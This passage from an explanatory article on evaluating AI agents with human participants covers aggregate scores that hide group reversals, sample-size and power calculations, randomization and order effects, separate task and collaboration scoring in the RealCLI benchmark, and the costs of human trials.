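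### An average that hides a reversal

Suppose a developer tests two agents on the same tasks with five kinds of partner. The developer did not use the two partner models during development. The numbers are invented success rates, in percent.

| Partner | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agent | 95 | 80 |
| First withheld model | 88 | 78 |
| Second withheld model | 84 | 76 |
| Experienced users | 70 | 74 |
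| New users | 48 | 68 |
| **Average of all five** | **77.0** | **75.2** |

Agent A has the higher average, but agent B does better with both groups of people. A's lead comes entirely from its AI partners, which make up three of the five rows. Including more AI partners in the table would increase that lead without adding evidence about users.

The results with people should therefore have their own summary:

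| People only | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the two groups | 59 | 71 |
| Worst group | 48 | 68 |
| Spread between groups | 22 | 6 |
| Transfer gap | 36 | 9 |

The mean, the worst group's score and the spread each make up for a weakness in the others. The mean can hide a group that the agent serves badly. The worst group's score reveals that problem, but when groups are small, the lowest score may be due to chance. A small spread is good only if the mean is high, since an agent that fails with everyone also has a small spread.

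The mean also depends on how the developer weights the groups. If 80% of the real users are new, the means become 52.4 for A and 69.2 for B, so B's lead grows from 12 points to almost 17. Reporting each group's score lets readers apply their own weights.

With new users, A scored 48% and B scored 68%, so A fell at least 20 points short of what was possible, apart from sampling error. A's score alone could not show this, because new users might do badly with any partner.

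### How many conversations

With people, an agent succeeded in 63.6% of τ-bench conversations, and with the most favorable simulator it succeeded in 77.8%. To plan a study that could detect a difference of this size, a researcher can use a standard formula that Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, set out for medical trials. The number of conversations per condition is

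m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The last factor equals 1 when each participant has one conversation. The calculation is then

7.85 × (0.2315 + 0.1727) / 0.142² ≈ 158.

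A slightly different version of the formula gives 161, so about 160 independent conversations per condition is a reasonable target. If one condition uses a simulator, the developer can run thousands of simulated conversations and nearly eliminate sampling error in that condition. About 90 human conversations are then enough.

The last factor in the formula is the design effect, which accounts for participants who have several conversations each. Here *n* is the number of conversations per person, and ρ measures how similar one person's results are to each other. If ρ is 0, the result of a person's first conversation doesn't help predict the second, whereas if ρ is 1, all their conversations turn out the same and only the first adds information. The table gives the number of people needed in each condition.

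| Conversations per person | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158 | 158 | 158 |
| 4 | 40 | 52 | 75 |
| 10 | 16 | 30 | 59 |

Asking each person for more conversations reduces the number of people needed but raises the total number of conversations. If the correlation between outcomes from the same person (ρ) is 0.3, a study needs either 158 people with one conversation each or 59 people with ten each. The second design takes 590 conversations, nearly four times as many. A small pilot can give a rough estimate of ρ.

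The analysis must also account for the grouping. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on a reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one obtained by treating every question as independent. The same problem arises when several people attempt the same task. One simple remedy is to average each participant's results and compare the averages. Rutterford and colleagues also describe mixed models, regressions that estimate how much results vary from person to person.

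A study needs fewer people if each person tries both agents, because a patient or skilled participant then tends to raise both agents' scores. Miller recommends the same kind of pairing when two models answer the same questions. If the paired scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

Published studies are often much smaller than these calculations suggest they should be. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a survey of user studies at leading venues in human-computer interaction, in which the median study had 20 participants and three quarters had 46 or fewer. A small sample can be enough for some questions, and the same paper calculates that about 37 people, each ranking four versions of a system, can reveal even weak agreement about which is best. But a study of 20 people with one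 conversation each can't reliably detect a 14-point difference in success.

Detecting smaller differences takes many more conversations, about 1,400 per condition to distinguish 63.6% from 68.6%. Claims of equality also need large samples, because failing to find a difference in a small study doesn't show that there is none. The developer has to decide in advance how large a shortfall would matter. If an agent and a human partner both have a true success rate of 70%, it takes about 330 conversations with each to show with 80% power that the agent is less than 10 points worse.

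A table with many cells will also show some differences by chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalyzed a published ranking of nine models from 2024 or earlier on a test of 14,042 questions. After a correction for the 36 possible comparisons between pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighboring models were no longer statistically significant. Chandrahas had only the overall accuracies, and a question-by-question analysis might have confirmed more of the gaps. Human trials have far fewer observations, so the developer should name one main comparison before the trial and treat the rest as exploratory.

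Researchers also need to set the rules for excluding participants in advance, because those rules can affect whether a result is statistically significant, as they did in the 2019 Overcooked trial.

### Random assignment, order and practice

A computer should randomly assign each participant to an agent. If agent A's participants sign up in March and agent B's in April, the groups may differ in ways that nobody measured.

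When each person tries both agents, the order can affect the comparison. Suppose practice with the interface adds six points to everyone's second session. If everyone starts with A, B's average rises by six points. If a random half start with A and the rest start with B, both averages rise by three points and the difference between them stays the same.

This balancing fails if working with A first affects the second session differently than working with B first. Someone who has learned to give A very short commands may keep doing so with B, which might need more detail, while people who start with B bring no such habit to A. Comparing only the first sessions avoids the problem but discards half the data. Participants also remember tasks they have already done, so they need different tasks with the second agent, and every task should appear equally often with each agent.

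When people improve over repeated sessions, they may be learning the task or learning how to work with a particular agent. To tell which, a researcher can keep the agent unchanged for several sessions and then randomly switch half of the participants to another one. If their scores stay up after the switch, they had mostly learned the task. If their scores fall, they may have learned habits that suited only the first agent, or the second agent may be worse. A third group that uses the second agent from the start would help distinguish between these two explanations.

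People who dislike an agent may stop coming to sessions, which makes the average among those who remain look better. Researchers should therefore report how many people started with each agent and how many finished. Companies also update hosted models, so researchers have to keep the same version throughout the study.

### What to record besides success

An agent can raise the success rate by making the person do more of the work. Measuring the person's time and effort reveals this if the evaluation records time spent reading and typing separately from time spent waiting. Zhou and colleagues' survey is a useful starting point because it covers efficiency, the number of clarifying questions, the effort of answering them and whether the person would use the agent again. It also has a separate answer option for requests that company policy ruled out, so a correct refusal doesn't have to count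 as a failure.

The record should also show how misunderstandings begin and end. For each one, researchers can note who spotted it, how many messages it took to repair and whether it came back. Two agents may both succeed in 70% of conversations, but users may have to correct one of them five times in a conversation. Researchers often learn little about this from simulated users, because many of these push back less than people do.

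Ratings should come from the people who took part, since team scores in Hanabi were a poor guide to how people rated their partners.

Finally, the results need baselines. In this invented example, everyone has the same task and the same time limit.

| Who does the task | Success | Each person's working time |
|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 62% | 14 minutes |
| A person with the agent | 70% | 9 minutes |
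| Two people | 78% | 11 minutes |
| The agent alone, with complete instructions | 75% | None |

People succeed more often with the agent than alone and spend five minutes less. A human partner would help more but would take up a second person's time. The last row shows that the agent could do better still with all the information at the start, so some of the loss probably occurs when the person explains the task or acts on the answer. The medical trial found a much larger loss of this kind when people had to name a relevant condition.

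For a customer-service agent, the equivalent of the human pair is a trained employee with the same tools and policy document, talking to the same kinds of customers.

### Scoring the task and the collaboration separately

*RealCLI*, a benchmark from October (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), measures how well an agent collaborates as well as whether it finishes the job. It has 101 command-line tasks, such as cleaning data or managing files. In one mode, the agent gets complete instructions and works alone. In the other, the goal and final check are the same, but a user reveals the requirements gradually, changes some of them and occasionally asks for something risky.

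GLM-5.3, a language model, plays the user from a script. Claude Opus 4.8 then judges the collaboration from the transcript and the state of the computer, using a checklist for each situation. A checklist might include whether the agent backed up a file before overwriting it.

In Claude Code, one of three programs that ran the agents, the 11 models succeeded in 47.4% of runs alone and 46.8% with the simulated user. But in 17.9% of matched runs, an agent that had failed alone succeeded with the user, and in 18.5% the reverse happened. Chance could account for much of this switching, which Liu and colleagues see as evidence that interaction changes which tasks succeed. If an agent completes a task three times in four, two runs under identical conditions will have different outcomes 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25). Comparing repeated runs within each mode would show how much of the switching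 the user causes.

The separate scores are more informative. Of the successful runs with a user, 91.0% failed at least one collaboration check. Agents followed a series of changing requests in 98.8% of cases but kept to earlier constraints in only 54.4%. The next table shows four models running in a program called Terminus-2.

| Model | Task success with the user | Collaboration score |
|---|---|---|
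| Claude Opus 5 | 62.4% | 60.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54.5% | 14.6 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 51.5% | 45.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.5% | 19.1 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed slightly more tasks than Qwen3.8 Max, but its collaboration score was less than a third of Qwen's. The same DeepSeek model scored 53.5 for collaboration in Claude Code, so these scores apply to a model together with the program that runs it.

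The scoring rule may exaggerate such swings. An agent gets full credit for a type of situation if it passes every check in at least 75% of the tasks where that situation arises, and no credit otherwise. Moving from 74% to 76% can therefore change a score as much as moving from 0% to 100%. Liu and colleagues also multiply task success by collaboration to get a joint score. An agent with 80% task success and 40% collaboration gets the same 32% as one with 40% task success and 80% collaboration, though users might find them very different to work with, so the separate scores are more informative.

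Another difficulty is that some models had more than one role. GLM-5.3 played the user and was also one of the agents under test, so in some runs it played both. Claude Opus 4.8 judged its own runs and those of its successor, Claude Opus 5, which had the best overall result. A second judge from another company would be a useful check, though this overlap doesn't show that the judge was biased.

Liu and colleagues audited the simulated user and found no harmful departure from its role in 98.0% of the runs they checked, which is good evidence that GLM-5.3 followed the script. The audit doesn't show whether programmers behave like the scripted user. Testing that would require programmers to take the user's place. A trial with a few dozen of these tasks would be a natural next step, since the final checks and checklists could stay the same.

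### Are human trials worth the trouble?

Cost is a weaker objection to testing with real people than it sounds when the assistant serves the general public. A tutoring conversation with a real person cost Dou and colleagues $5.33. At that price, two conditions of 158 conversations each cost about $1,700, plus the staff time to prepare the trial. The objection is much stronger for an agent that works with surgeons or air traffic controllers, who are expensive and hard to recruit.

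Automatic judges can reduce the number of human ratings an evaluation needs. Usually, a model rates every conversation, people rate a random sample, and the model's average is corrected by its average error on that sample. In simulations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that this became worthwhile once the squared correlation between human and model ratings reached about 0.4. At that level, 100 human ratings combined with the model's ratings are about as informative as 150 human ratings alone. People still have to hold the conversations if the claim is about people, because the method reduces only the human rating required.

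The more serious problem is that a new model can come out before a trial ends. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and Opus 5 in July, so a three-month trial of Opus 4.8 that began at its release would have ended after Opus 5 came out. The medical trial's models were already old when its results appeared.

A developer can reuse a trial's tasks, interface and results for people working alone or in pairs when testing the next version of an agent. The developer can also include the same old agent in every trial as a reference. If scores with the old agent rise too, the new participants are probably more skilled, which would explain at least part of the new agent's higher scores.

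A developer could also run a short trial with real users for each release. With 40 conversations per version and a starting success rate of 63.6%, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 30 percentage points, so it would catch a disastrous update but miss most smaller declines. Over several releases, these trials would also show whether the simulator's scores rise and fall with those of real users. A developer needs that evidence before relying on the simulator between trials.
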